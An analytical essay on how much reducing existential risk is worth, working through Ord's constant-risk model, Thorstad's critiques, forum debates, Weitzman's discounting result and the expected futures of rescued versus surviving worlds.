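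Grilo replied that someone with a bullet 25 centimetres from their head has a life expectancy of a thousandth of a second, and that if humanity is in that position, its expected future isn't astronomical either. But a thousandth of a second is the person's life expectancy if nobody intervenes, and the value of intervening depends on how long they will live *if the bullet misses*. *W* is defined given survival for the same reason.

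Larks's example, however, explicitly assumes that the target is "otherwise a normal person who didn't often get shot at". A soldier saved from one bullet in battle might be hit by another a minute later. Cotton-Barratt made the same exception, noting that nearly dying can be evidence of being in a dangerous situation. The analogies show that a very short intervention can have a very long benefit, but they don't establish whether humanity is more like the passer-by or the soldier. Larks thought advanced AI was a danger humanity would have to survive only once, which would make humanity more like the passer-by.

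Dan Keys, another commenter, argued that some rescued worlds must have great futures. Among many civilisations at about our level of technology, some will eventually achieve astronomical value, and some of those will have narrowly escaped extinction. Some of the civilisations that did go extinct will have differed from these only in luck, and would have had great futures if someone had saved them. Unless such cases are extremely rare, preventing a randomly chosen extinction has an enormous expected value. Another commenter, Linch, asked whether there was much reason to believe that any civilisation achieves astronomical value. Grilo replied to Keys that such civilisations are "indeed vanishingly rare".

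The average rescued world would have a short future only if rescues of worlds with vast futures were extremely rare. If one rescue in a billion saved a world with a future of 10⁵² lives, the average would be at least 10⁴³ lives. For the average to be as low as ten billion lives, fewer than one rescue in 10⁴² could save such a world. It is hard to see what evidence could make anyone confident that such rescues are so rare, especially someone who thinks the average over all worlds is as high as 10⁵² lives.

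### What later risks have to do

A commenter called tobycrisford made the most precise objection. Let *U* be the expected value of the future if humanity survives the next year. Lowering the chance of extinction in that year by some amount adds *U* times that amount, so if *U* is astronomical and the reduction isn't tiny, the gain is astronomical too. The chance of reaching the distant future is the chance of surviving this year, times the chance of surviving the next, and so on. Raising the first factor raises the whole product, unless the later factors fall by exactly enough to compensate.

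Grilo confirmed that he expected the later factors to fall. He thought it was much easier to move probability from extinction in 2025 to extinction in 2026 than to an astronomically valuable future. He didn't think people would become worse at preventing disasters. This seemed to tobycrisford to require a "weird conspiracy" among the later years.

An intervention can lower the later factors somewhat without making any world more dangerous. Suppose that the well-run and badly run worlds keep their risks of 2% and 38% in the next century. Without any intervention, 61% of the worlds that reach the next century are well run, and the average risk in that century is 16%. If an intervention removed all of this century's risk, every badly run world would survive too, raising the average risk in the next century to 20%. The objection overlooks this because it uses a single *U* for all worlds. The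 expected future of the worlds that would have survived anyway may be much larger than that of the worlds the intervention saves.

The offset in this example is only partial. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by 20 points, from 80% to 100%, and the chance of surviving both centuries by 13 points, from 67% to 80%. Grilo is right that worlds saved from one extinction are more likely than others to go extinct later. But his conclusion requires an almost complete offset, and he gives no mechanism that would produce one.

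Grilo's main evidence is that he knows of no intervention whose measured benefits to wellbeing last more than a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt answered that our ability to measure long-term effects is "kind of lousy", so their absence from the data is weak evidence against them. He suggested conserving species as a possible exception, because an extinct species doesn't come back. Grilo replied that he was asking about wellbeing, and doubted that preserving a species would raise it permanently.

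The idea that effects fade can also be true without supporting Grilo's conclusion. According to tobycrisford, effects fade in the sense that today's actions can barely change the risk in a distant year *given that humanity reaches that year*, or how good life is then. If both stay the same, anything that makes humanity more likely to reach that year keeps its full value. The benefit of a rescue lasts because the people exist, even if nobody remembers the rescue or feels any other effect of it.

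Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the *Better Futures* essays, illustrated the usual view with a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, whose only way off is a dangerous week on a life raft. Anyone who survives the week can expect a normal lifespan. In a second version, the castaway can instead wait two months for a ship that is certain to come, but waiting will permanently damage their health. Similarly, the measures needed to prevent extinction might rule out the best futures. Here the rescue causes the harm, unlike in the problem of fragile worlds. The covariance formula assumes that the action doesn't change *W*, so any such harm has to be subtracted afterwards.

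Moorhouse also considered futures that are worse than nothing. Preventing extinction would then make both good and terrible futures more likely, and he thought anyone recommending it would need to explain why the result was good overall. The formula covers this case because *W* can be negative. He agreed that the usual picture can mislead people about how obvious it is that preventing extinction is valuable, and he left open how closely our situation resembles the life raft.

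The discussion ended without agreement. Grilo still guessed that the future is astronomically valuable and that no intervention is astronomically cost-effective. His critic tobycrisford agreed about the interventions, but on the grounds that the expected future probably isn't astronomical. Cotton-Barratt also thought the claim of an astronomical expected future was the right thing to be sceptical about.

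An astronomically long future requires extremely low risk in almost every century. If this century is like the others, there is hardly any risk to remove now. If the risk is high now and stays high, there is much more to remove, but the future is short. A large *D* and an enormous *W* can occur in the same world only if the present is unusually dangerous and the danger will pass. In tobycrisford's comparison, humanity is playing Russian roulette now but is about to stop.

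## How much is a rescue worth if the danger never recedes?

Suppose that every century carries the same existential risk *r*, and that every century humanity survives has the same value *v*. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) calculated the value of reducing the risk under these assumptions. He found this value to be "large, but not overwhelming", and used the model to show what else would have to be true for it to be vast.

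Most readers learned about Ord's model from other people. Sittler, who also writes as Tom Adamczewski, explained Ord's unpublished draft at about twice its length while he was an undergraduate. Ord later included a version shorter than the draft in an appendix to his book *The Precipice* (2020). Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credited the model to both men. Adamczewski objected in the comments on a forum post of the same title that the model "is definitely the work of Ord", and Thorstad's later version, *High risk, low reward*, attributes it to Ord. Muñoz Morán has extended the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. According to Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, one limit of the model is that it counts in whole centuries and so can't represent anything that needs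 a shorter unit of time.

### Why the size of the risk cancels out

Before humanity has faced this century's risk, its future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or four centuries at a risk of 20%.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of catastrophe falls by *D* = *fr*, and a rescued world has an expected future of *W* = *v*/*r*. The action is therefore worth

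*D* × *W* = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain from halving the risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% saves one world in ten, and each saved world has an expected future of five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a risk of 2% saves only one world in a hundred, but each has an expected future of fifty centuries, so the gain is also half a century. When the risk is higher, halving it saves more worlds, but their expected futures are shorter by the same factor.

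Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, because humanity would be certain to survive the century but would start the next one in the same position as now. Someone who assumed that every rescued world would last Bostrom's billion years would value halving a 20% risk at a million centuries, which is two million times too much.

A century of human existence is still worth a lot. With ten billion people alive, it contains a trillion years of life, so removing 1% of this century's risk is worth ten billion years of life. But the value is proportional to the share of risk removed. Thorstad considers an action that removes a trillionth of the risk, which on these numbers is worth one year of life. He suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

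Ord thought that a gain of this size matched the difficulty of achieving it. To halve this century's risk, people might have to give up new technologies or accept much stronger security and surveillance, and in return they could expect an extra half-century of civilisation. He also thought that choosing a moderate level of risk offered no escape, since "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

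The results so far apply to relative reductions. If the action instead removes a fixed amount *f* from the risk, then *D* = *f* and the value is *fv*/*r*. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%, because the safer world's expected lifespan is a hundred times as long. Pessimism about the risk therefore lowers the value of an absolute reduction, though it doesn't affect the value of a relative one. The maximum value is *v* in both cases, since no action can remove more risk than there is.

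The right formula depends on how hard it is to reduce large risks compared with small ones. Sittler follows Ord in preferring the relative version, on the grounds that a percentage point of risk is much harder to remove when few are left. Pessimism would then *raise* the value of an effort only if the effort removed a larger fraction of a high risk than of a low one. This could happen, since a world may be dangerous because nobody has taken the easy precautions. Even then, the value would be at most *v*.

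People who want more spending on reducing existential risk usually emphasise how high the risk is, and sceptics reply that it is low. Thorstad observes that, unless the danger will pass, each side's argument may have helped the other.

### What if later centuries are worth more?

Nobody in this debate believes that every century will have the same value. Thorstad called the assumption "bonkers". Later centuries may contain more people, living longer and better lives, so he also tries several kinds of growth in value. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius.

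The calculation is the same as before, except that *W* is now a sum in which later centuries count for more. The value of a relative reduction rises from *fv* to *fv*/*r* under linear growth, *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² under quadratic growth and *fv*(6 − 6*r* + *r*²)/*r*³ under cubic growth. For an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk, the results are:

| Growth in the value of a century | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
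|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth makes the action worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when the risk is low. Without growth, the action is worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 0.2% per century, but with quadratic growth it is worth about 11,000 times as much at 0.2%. A civilisation has to last a long time to benefit from quadratic growth, and at 20% it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten more centuries. Thorstad concludes that growth can make existential risk reduction astronomically valuable only for people who think the risk is low.

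The table also rests on the generous assumption that growth starts immediately. If cubic expansion through space began ten centuries from now, a world at 20% risk would probably not survive until then.

If the value of each century instead grows exponentially, by 20% a century, and the risk is also 20%, the same action is worth only 0.6*v* under Thorstad's formula. But with 25% growth and the same 20% risk, the expected value of the future is infinite, because each century's extra value fully makes up for the smaller chance of reaching it. That growth rate is only about 0.2% a year, so growth could easily outpace even a high risk for a while.

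Exponential growth couldn't continue forever. Thorstad calculates that if income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 11,000 years. He adds that exponential growth in wealth needn't mean exponential growth in wellbeing, since Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but surely not a million times better off.

Growth that merely keeps pace with the risk for a limited time has a modest effect. Sittler considers a risk of 10% a century and a population that grows by 11% a century, which is just enough to offset it. After fifteen centuries the population would be about five times today's, and Earth might be able to support that many people. Halving this century's risk would then add the equivalent of about 0.8 centuries at today's population over the whole period, roughly twice as much as without growth. (Sittler gives 8.3 centuries, but his calculation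 leaves out a factor of 10%, the risk itself.)

### A sudden leap in value

Slow growth is therefore little threat to Ord's conclusion, but a sudden leap in value is a more serious one. One commenter on the forum post argued that a civilisation would expand very rapidly and then run out of room, so its value per century would shoot up and level off. Judging by the share of the sun's energy that people now use, he thought the eventual level might be more than a billion times the present century's. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that Earth can support 10¹⁰ lives per century and the solar system 10¹⁹, which is a billion times as many.

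Suppose the value of a century rises a billionfold ten centuries from now, while the risk stays at 20% per century. A world that survives this century has an 11% chance of reaching that increase, and can expect five centuries after it. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about ten million *v*. Someone who gave this scenario only a 1% chance would still value the reduction at about 100,000*v*. Reducing risk can therefore have astronomical value even if the danger is permanent, provided that the increase is large and comes soon. If it came 83 centuries from now, it would add only about one *v* to the value of the reduction.

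For the same reason, the solar system matters more here than the galaxy. Thorstad recalculates Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10³⁶ future lives in the Milky Way and gets 4 × 10²⁵ at a risk of 20%, which is still enormous. But he generously assumes that the galaxy's population is spread evenly over time, as if people already filled it. Filling it would take hundreds of centuries even at the speed of light, and at 20% the chance of surviving 500 centuries is less than one in 10⁴⁸.

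Thorstad replied to the commenter that he hadn't considered this pattern of growth and would like to see someone model it. He also argues more generally, in *Three mistakes*, that the number of people a place could support is a poor guide to how many will live there. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries despite plentiful food and labour-saving machines. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world average falls from about 2.3 children per woman to 1.66 and stays there, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. On that projection, the whole human future is worth no more than two or three centuries at ten billion people, even without a catastrophe.

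Settling space wouldn't necessarily change this much. Thorstad uses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which people start to settle the stars after a thousand years, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on making humanity more likely to survive that millennium with spending it on a sure gain of 10,000 years of healthy life. Working on survival does more good if the risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would stay in each new home until it became crowded. If that takes a thousand years and the next star is five light-years away, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century.

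These are good reasons to doubt that a leap will happen, but they can't make its probability negligible. Thorstad acknowledges that the projections may be wrong, and nobody can be confident that birth rates will stay low for thousands of years. He also points out that digital minds, if they are possible, might be programmed to value expansion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a billionfold leap within ten centuries would add about ten *v* to the value of the action, a hundred times what Ord's model gives. Ord's conclusion therefore requires both that the danger be permanent and that the value of a century stay within bounds during the few dozen centuries that a dangerous world might plausibly last.

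### When other dangers remain

Most work on existential risk addresses one danger at a time. Let *b* be the risk from that danger in each century, and let the *background risk* be the risk from everything else, so that the two add up to *r*. Removing a fraction *f* of the one danger this century lowers the total risk by *fb*. A rescued world still has an expected future of *v*/*r*, because all the dangers are back the next century. The work is therefore worth *fbv*/*r*. (This assumes that two catastrophes never fall in the same century. Allowing for that would lower the value a little, since some worlds saved from one danger would succumb to another.)

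Suppose that engineered pandemics contribute 3 percentage points to a total risk of 20% per century, and that a programme removes 1% of this century's pandemic risk. The programme lowers the total by 0.03 points, and each rescued world can expect five centuries, so it is worth 0.0015*v*. If pandemics were the only danger, a rescued world could expect 33 centuries and the same programme would be worth 0.01*v*. With the total risk at 20%, even removing all of this century's pandemic risk would be worth only 0.15*v*.

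The value of preventing pandemics therefore depends on facts unrelated to disease. If some other danger turned out to add another 20 percentage points to the risk in every century, the programme's value would halve, even though it would prevent just as many pandemics.

Thorstad applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of biosecurity. They consider spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and assume that such a catastrophe would cost 10¹⁶ years of life, which is ten billion people for a million years. They use three methods to estimate how many catastrophes to expect per century, and get three ranges for the cost of saving a year of life. Thorstad recalculates the costs for a total risk of 20% a century and a programme that lowers only this century's risk:

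| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original cost per year of life | Cost if total risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

(Thorstad's table has $5.00 where this one has $0.50, but the inputs give $0.50.)

The costs in the last column are about two thousand times the original ones because each rescued world lasts 10,000 centuries in the original estimate and five in Thorstad's. If the programme also lowered biological risk by 1% in every later century, the costs in the last column would be a fifth as large.

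For comparison, Thorstad uses a cost of $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. All three revised ranges are above that, most of them far above. Looking at the ranges separately is a little unfair to biosecurity, because someone who is unsure which method is right should average the expected number of catastrophes across all three, and the first method contributes most of that average. Weighting the methods equally and taking the middle of each range gives a cost of about $1,200 per year of life, which is much lower than most of the table suggests but still twelve times the global health benchmark.

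A lower total risk helps. At 1% a century, the first method gives a cost of $50 or less, which is below the benchmark, but the other two still give costs between $1,800 and $150,000.

Other dangers weaken the case for biosecurity mainly if they persist beyond this century, so the name "background risk" is slightly misleading. In the pandemic example, if the other 17 points of risk disappeared after this century, a rescued world could expect 33 centuries again, and the programme would be worth the full 0.01*v*. Thorstad acknowledges that *Three mistakes* mostly sets aside the possibility that the danger will pass. His revised costs are correct for a world that faces a 20% risk forever, but people who expect the risk to fall have no reason to accept them.

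### Is permanent danger a reasonable assumption?

A commenter on the forum post doubted that the people who put this century's risk near 20% expected a similar risk in every later century. Thorstad agreed, and said his paper could be read as an argument that such people had better expect the danger to pass.

Another objection is that any constant risk makes very long survival practically impossible. Even at 0.01% a century, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting ten billion years, and the commenter who raised this found it "quite absurd" to be so sure. Thorstad answered that a real chance of lasting forever requires the risk to keep falling quickly enough. He said this may well happen, but that people who believe it will should explain why.

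Sittler offers a different defence. To survive for a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries, and it isn't overconfident to doubt that so many things will all go right. This is persuasive only if each century brings a fresh danger, however well the earlier ones went. Sittler borrows Bostrom's picture of how that could happen, in which inventing technologies is like drawing balls from an urn. A few of the balls are black, and drawing one destroys the civilisation that drew it. If the urn never runs out, the next ball could be black even after a thousand safe draws.

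On the opposite view, most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics. A civilisation that had lasted another thousand centuries would almost certainly have dealt with them, so its risk would be low. Sittler thinks a constant risk is quite implausible on this view. Risk might also fall because the urn runs out, once people have invented everything that can be invented. But if humanity first has to get through 500 more technologies that each carry a 1% risk, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching that point.

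The risk could also rise over time. Sittler mentions the possibility that every civilisation eventually reaches a stage where many of the technologies left to discover would destroy it, perhaps weapons against which no defence is possible. If the risk rose from 20% this century to 50% in every later one, a rescued world could expect two centuries instead of the five it could expect at a constant 20%.

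### Would a larger population be harder to destroy?

The commenter who proposed the billionfold leap also argued that growth would make humanity safer. Extinction requires everyone to die, which is surely harder with 10²⁰ people than with a hundred. If humanity lived in ten settlements, each with an independent 50% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be only about 0.1%. Centuries would then become safer as they became more valuable, whereas in Ord's model and Thorstad's versions of it, the value grows while the risk stays fixed. Sittler makes the same exception to his own model for a future in which people live around many stars and disasters don't spread between them.

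The commenter conceded that the effect could be the opposite. If a single person could destroy everything, more people would mean more danger, unless they were extremely well governed.

Thorstad doubts that population growth would change his conclusions much. In *High risk, low reward* he explains why settling other planets, in particular, might not help. It would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, out of a total of one in six. If those risks held in every century, removing the natural ones would lengthen the expected future of a rescued world from 6 centuries to 6.004. Most of his total comes from engineered pandemics and from artificial intelligence with goals unlike ours. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that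 a few colonists on Mars would defeat a machine able to take control of all life on Earth.

This is convincing for artificial intelligence but less so for pandemics. Another commenter pointed out that people on Mars would live behind airlocks and have plenty of warning if everyone on Earth started dying. Thorstad agreed that this would stop an ordinary pandemic, but said pessimists worry about stranger ones, such as a virus that silently infects everybody before it becomes deadly. Such a virus might well reach Mars too. The commenter still thought more colonies would make humanity more resilient, and that their number could double every century. Thorstad replied that this would mean over a million settled planets in twenty centuries, when even the nearest star is more than four light-years away.

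Settlements many light-years apart would be better protected. If nothing travels faster than light, they could have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from one of them. Thorstad accepts this, but expects it to take many millennia to settle places that far apart. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has about one chance in 7,500 of surviving another four millennia.

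## What changes when we do not know how dangerous our world is?

Ord's model takes the risk per century as known, but nobody knows it. People who think the danger is probably high and permanent will usually also give some credence to a much safer world, and even a little credence makes the expected future very long. This seems to make preventing a catastrophe more valuable too.

### An example with two worlds

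Suppose we are 90% confident that we live in a dangerous world, where existential risk is 20% per century, and 10% confident that we live in a safe world, where it is 0.01% per century. An action removes a tenth of this century's risk in whichever world we live in, and every century is worth *v*.

If humanity survives this century, it can expect 5 centuries in the dangerous world and 10,000 in the safe one. There is a 72% chance that our world is dangerous and survives the century (90% × 80%), and almost a 10% chance that it is safe and survives. The average future of the worlds that survive is therefore

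(72% × 5 + 10% × 10,000) / 82% ≈ 1,224 centuries.

The action lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in the dangerous world and by 0.001 points in the safe one, or about 1.8 points on average. The simple product is 1.8% of 1,224 centuries, or 22*v*.

If we calculate each world's contribution separately, the dangerous world adds 0.9 × 2% × 5 = 0.09 centuries and the safe world adds 0.1 × 0.001% × 10,000 = 0.01. Together they make the action worth 0.1*v*, so the simple product is 220 times too high. Only one rescue in 18,000 happens in the safe world, and a rescued world can expect about 5.6 centuries.

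A commenter on Thorstad's forum post, who credited the point to a friend, called this mistake "borrowing". The usual estimate combines the reduction in risk from permanently vulnerable worlds, where there are many catastrophes to prevent, with the long future of invulnerable worlds, where there are hardly any. The commenter thought the real value lay in worlds where the danger is high now but will pass, which this example leaves out.

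The size of the error depends on how unsure we are:

| Credence in the safe world | Expected centuries, surviving worlds | Expected centuries, rescued worlds | Simple product | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 130 | 5.1 | 2.6*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 10% | 1,224 | 5.6 | 22*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 50% | 5,558 | 10 | 56*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 90% | 9,184 | 50 | 18*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

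The simple product gives the action's correct value only for someone who is certain about the risk, whether they think it is high or low. Even someone who is 90% sure that the world is safe would overestimate that value by a factor of 180 if they used the simple product.

The last column never changes because a relative reduction is worth *fv* in each world, as in Ord's model, and therefore on average. This holds for any set of credences, as long as the risk in each world is constant. Suppose someone finds every value of *r* between 0 and 100% equally likely. The chance of surviving one century is then a half, two centuries a third, three a quarter, and so on. These fractions add up to infinity, so the expected future is infinitely long and the simple product is infinite, but the action is still worth 0.1*v*.

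We shouldn't give the infinity much weight, because it comes entirely from risks extremely close to zero. If the risk couldn't be lower than one in a million per century, the surviving worlds would last only about 26 centuries on average, and the simple product would be 1.3*v*, which is still thirteen times too high.

It is easy to make this mistake with a correct formula. In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad passed on the mathematician David Holmes's observation that, in each of the models, the action is worth *fr*/(1 − *r*) times the expected value of the future, calculated before humanity has faced this century's risk. Here *r* is that risk and *f* is the fraction of it that the action removes. If the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it is worth a fortieth of the future's expected value. Thorstad inferred that reducing risk can't have astronomical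 value unless the future does.

His inference is sound, but the reverse doesn't follow. Holmes's formula is exact for a world whose risk we know. In the example, the future is worth about 1,003*v* on average before accounting for this century's risk, which averages 18%. Putting those two averages into the formula gives 22*v*, because the formula is then equivalent to the simple product.

### How average risk can fall although no world gets safer

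If humanity lasts for a while, that will change what we should believe about the two worlds. The dangerous world probably won't last ten centuries, and the safe one almost certainly will, so the worlds that remain are increasingly safe ones:

| Centuries survived | Chance of getting that far | Chance that a surviving world is the safe one | Average risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
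| 10 | 20% | 51% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 11% | 91% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.99% | 0.013% |

The average risk falls by a factor of more than a thousand, even though the risk in each world has not changed.

Another forum comment describes waking from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century. Before learning anything about the new world, most people would probably not expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st century. In the example they would be right, since they should put the risk at 1.9% instead of 18%. But as someone pointed out in reply, the story assumes that humanity has survived, because otherwise nobody would have woken up.

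Now suppose there is only one kind of world, and its risk actually follows the last column of the table. The risk is 18% this century, 9.8% in ten centuries, 1.9% in twenty, and so on, perhaps because people slowly learn to handle dangerous technology. If the world survives this century, it can then expect 1,224 centuries, whether or not the action saved it. The action still lowers the risk by 1.8 points, but it is now worth 22*v*.

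The forecast of how long humanity will last is identical in both cases. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 20%, the chance of surviving fifty is 10%, and in any given century the average risk among survivors is the same in both cases. Yet the action is worth 220 times as much in one case as in the other. Even a perfect forecast of average risk is therefore not enough to work out what a rescue is worth. We also need to know whether the average falls because worlds become safer or because the dangerous ones drop out of the average.

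### Is survival evidence of safety?

One of Thorstad's critics on the forum argued that a constant risk is implausible because the chances of surviving different centuries aren't independent. To face the 80th century from now, humanity must survive the 79 before it. Most worlds that manage this will have had a lower risk all along, rather than repeatedly getting lucky against a 10% risk, so their risk in the 80th century is probably low too.

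The critic compared this to basketball. If we expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, it was probably better than we thought. A model that fixes the team's chance at 30% in every game leaves out this possibility, so it makes good seasons look nearly impossible. In one season, three of the thirty NBA teams won so many games that such a model would have given each less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so.

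This is a good objection to using one fixed risk to predict how long humanity will last. The evidence from survival can also be very strong. A forum post, *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, compares the hypothesis that each high-risk year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe with the hypothesis that the chance is 5%. Twenty such years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely under the 5% hypothesis.

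Thorstad usually asks people who expect the risk to fall why it would. In reply to a related comment on another of his posts, he pointed out that on the standard story, technology causes the danger and is advancing rapidly. But the critic doesn't need to answer this, because selection lowers the average risk even if nothing in the world improves.

For the same reason, a rescued world's survival doesn't make it more likely to be safe. Getting through a century unaided is some evidence that a world is safe, but needing a rescue is strong evidence that it isn't. If the NBA picked one defeat in ten at random and changed it to a win, most of the extra wins would go to weak teams. Teams with winning records usually do well the next season, but that would be no reason to expect the same of teams that owed their records to the changed results.

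A rescued world might still be safe, and surviving for long enough would eventually show that it is. But it is so likely to be dangerous at the time of the rescue that humanity would have to survive another 44 centuries before the two possibilities were equally likely. Humanity's chance of lasting that long is about one in 9,000.

### Weitzman's lowest rate

Another reply draws on the economics of discounting. A discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Someone who cares equally about people at all times may still discount future benefits because humanity might go extinct first, and the discount rate then equals the yearly risk of extinction. The forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* assumes that this risk, averaged over unpredictable fluctuations, is constant in the long run. It calculates that humanity can expect another 8,200 years and about a trillion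 more people, far fewer than longtermists usually suppose.

The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022). He wrote that if humanity survives the next few centuries, it is more than 50% likely to reach a state in which the risk is close to zero. Its life expectancy is then nearly as long, in orders of magnitude, as if it were certain to reach that state. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to be more than 99% sure that no such state will ever come about.

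Shulman cited a result from the economist Martin Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Weitzman was thinking of projects such as slowing climate change, whose benefits arrive over centuries in which nobody knows what the interest rate will be. He supposes several scenarios, each with a probability *p* and its own rate *r*. If the rate in a scenario is constant, a dollar at time *t* is worth e^(−*rt*) dollars today, a number called the discount factor. To find what the dollar is worth when we don't know the scenario, Weitzman averages the discount factors, not the rates.

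The effective rate at time *t* is the rate at which this average is then shrinking. It equals the average of the scenarios' rates, weighted by *p* × e^(−*rt*). Relative to the scenario with the lowest rate, every other scenario loses weight exponentially, so the effective rate approaches the lowest rate over time. For example, if rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the effective rate starts at 3% and falls to about 1.1% after a hundred years.

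Selection by survival works the same way, with extinction risks in place of interest rates. The average risk in the last column of the previous table is Weitzman's effective rate, calculated for each century. He shows that when each scenario's rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under these weights. This is why the average risk in the example falls fastest around the tenth century, when the surviving worlds are split about evenly.

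For extinction, the discount factor is the probability that humanity still exists. If we are unsure which world we live in, that probability is the average over the possible worlds. This avoids a well-known difficulty that a reader of the forum essay raised. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that if we compare projects by their expected value at a future date instead of today, the effective discount rate rises over time towards the highest possible rate. Economists have argued about this since, though most of those involved now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion.

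Shulman is therefore right about the expected length of the future, and the essay's figure of 8,200 years is too low for anyone with a reasonable credence in a much safer world. Another reader correctly explained that we should work out the size of the future at each possible rate and then average the results. To value a rescue, however, we have to multiply each world's future by the fall in risk there before averaging.

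Weitzman assumes that the uncertainty about the investment's payoff is unrelated to the state of the world. This excludes rescues, which pay off mostly where the rate is high. He says in a footnote that the mathematics gets more complicated without this assumption but that his basic point survives, and he is right. Each world's weight is now *p* × *D* × e^(−*rt*), and the world with the lowest rate still eventually has the most weight. The action in our example adds to the very distant future only in the safe world.

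It adds very little, though. Shulman describes uncertainty about a low rate as reducing the very long future by a constant factor, so that someone with a 10% credence in a low rate can keep about a tenth of that future. This is roughly true for worlds that survive this century, 12% of which are safe, but for rescued worlds the factor is one in 18,000. The simple product therefore overstates a rescued world's chance of still existing in the very distant future by a factor of about 2,200.

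Shulman's comment relies only partly on Weitzman. Most of it lists reasons why a surviving civilisation would become safe, such as cheap ways to detect and block new diseases. If those reasons apply to worlds that are dangerous now, rescued worlds will have long futures too. But they will have long futures because they become safer, and Weitzman's result adds nothing to that explanation.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall (2024) uses Weitzman's kind of reasoning against Thorstad. The *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change, put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this estimate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of lasting that long is 37%, so someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should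 put it at about 18%. Rendall concludes that work on any particular risk would then be worth significantly more.

That is correct for a danger that is equally large on both estimates, as asteroids might be. Preventing an impact would save as many worlds at Ng's rate as at Stern's, and the rescued worlds could expect 5,500 years, the average of 10,000 and 1,000. But some dangers must be larger on Stern's estimate, because its total risk is higher. An action that removes a fixed fraction of the *total* risk for a year rescues ten worlds at Stern's rate for every one at Ng's, and the rescued worlds can expect only about 1,800 years on average. The action is worth the same fraction of one year of human existence on either estimate, so being unsure which is right does not add to its value.

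All these effects depend on lasting differences between worlds. Weitzman notes that if the rates always drift back towards a common average, his result can hold for centuries but not forever. The underlying risk probably does change over long periods, as a commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* observed. In an extreme case, each century independently has a 90% chance of a 20% risk and a 10% chance of a 0.01% risk. Humanity then faces an average risk of 18% every century and can expect 5.6 centuries if it survives this one. Needing a rescue is not evidence about the risk in later centuries, so rescued worlds can also expect 5.6 centuries. The simple product, 0.1*v*, is then correct.

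The expected future of a rescued world was also 5.6 centuries in the original example, where the differences in risk were permanent. If every world's risk is constant and the action removes the same fraction of it everywhere, the expected future of a rescued world is always *v* divided by the average risk. We would get the same answer by ignoring our uncertainty and assuming a risk of 18% forever. Thorstad's critics are right that such a calculation badly underestimates how long humanity can expect to last, but under these assumptions it gives the correct value for a rescue.

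### How demographers count a saved life

Demographers have formulas for the medical version of this problem. In *Targeting Lifesaving*, Vaupel and Yashin (1986) imagine that a fraction of the people who would have died are saved. They calculate the gain in average life expectancy by multiplying the number of deaths averted at each age by the years that people saved at that age can expect to live, then summing over all ages. This sum is E[*D·W*] with ages in place of worlds.

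The result can differ greatly from a simple product even when everyone of the same age is alike. At Sweden's 1982 death rates, a newborn boy could expect to live 72 years, but averting a male death added only about 11 years on average, because most deaths happen late in life.

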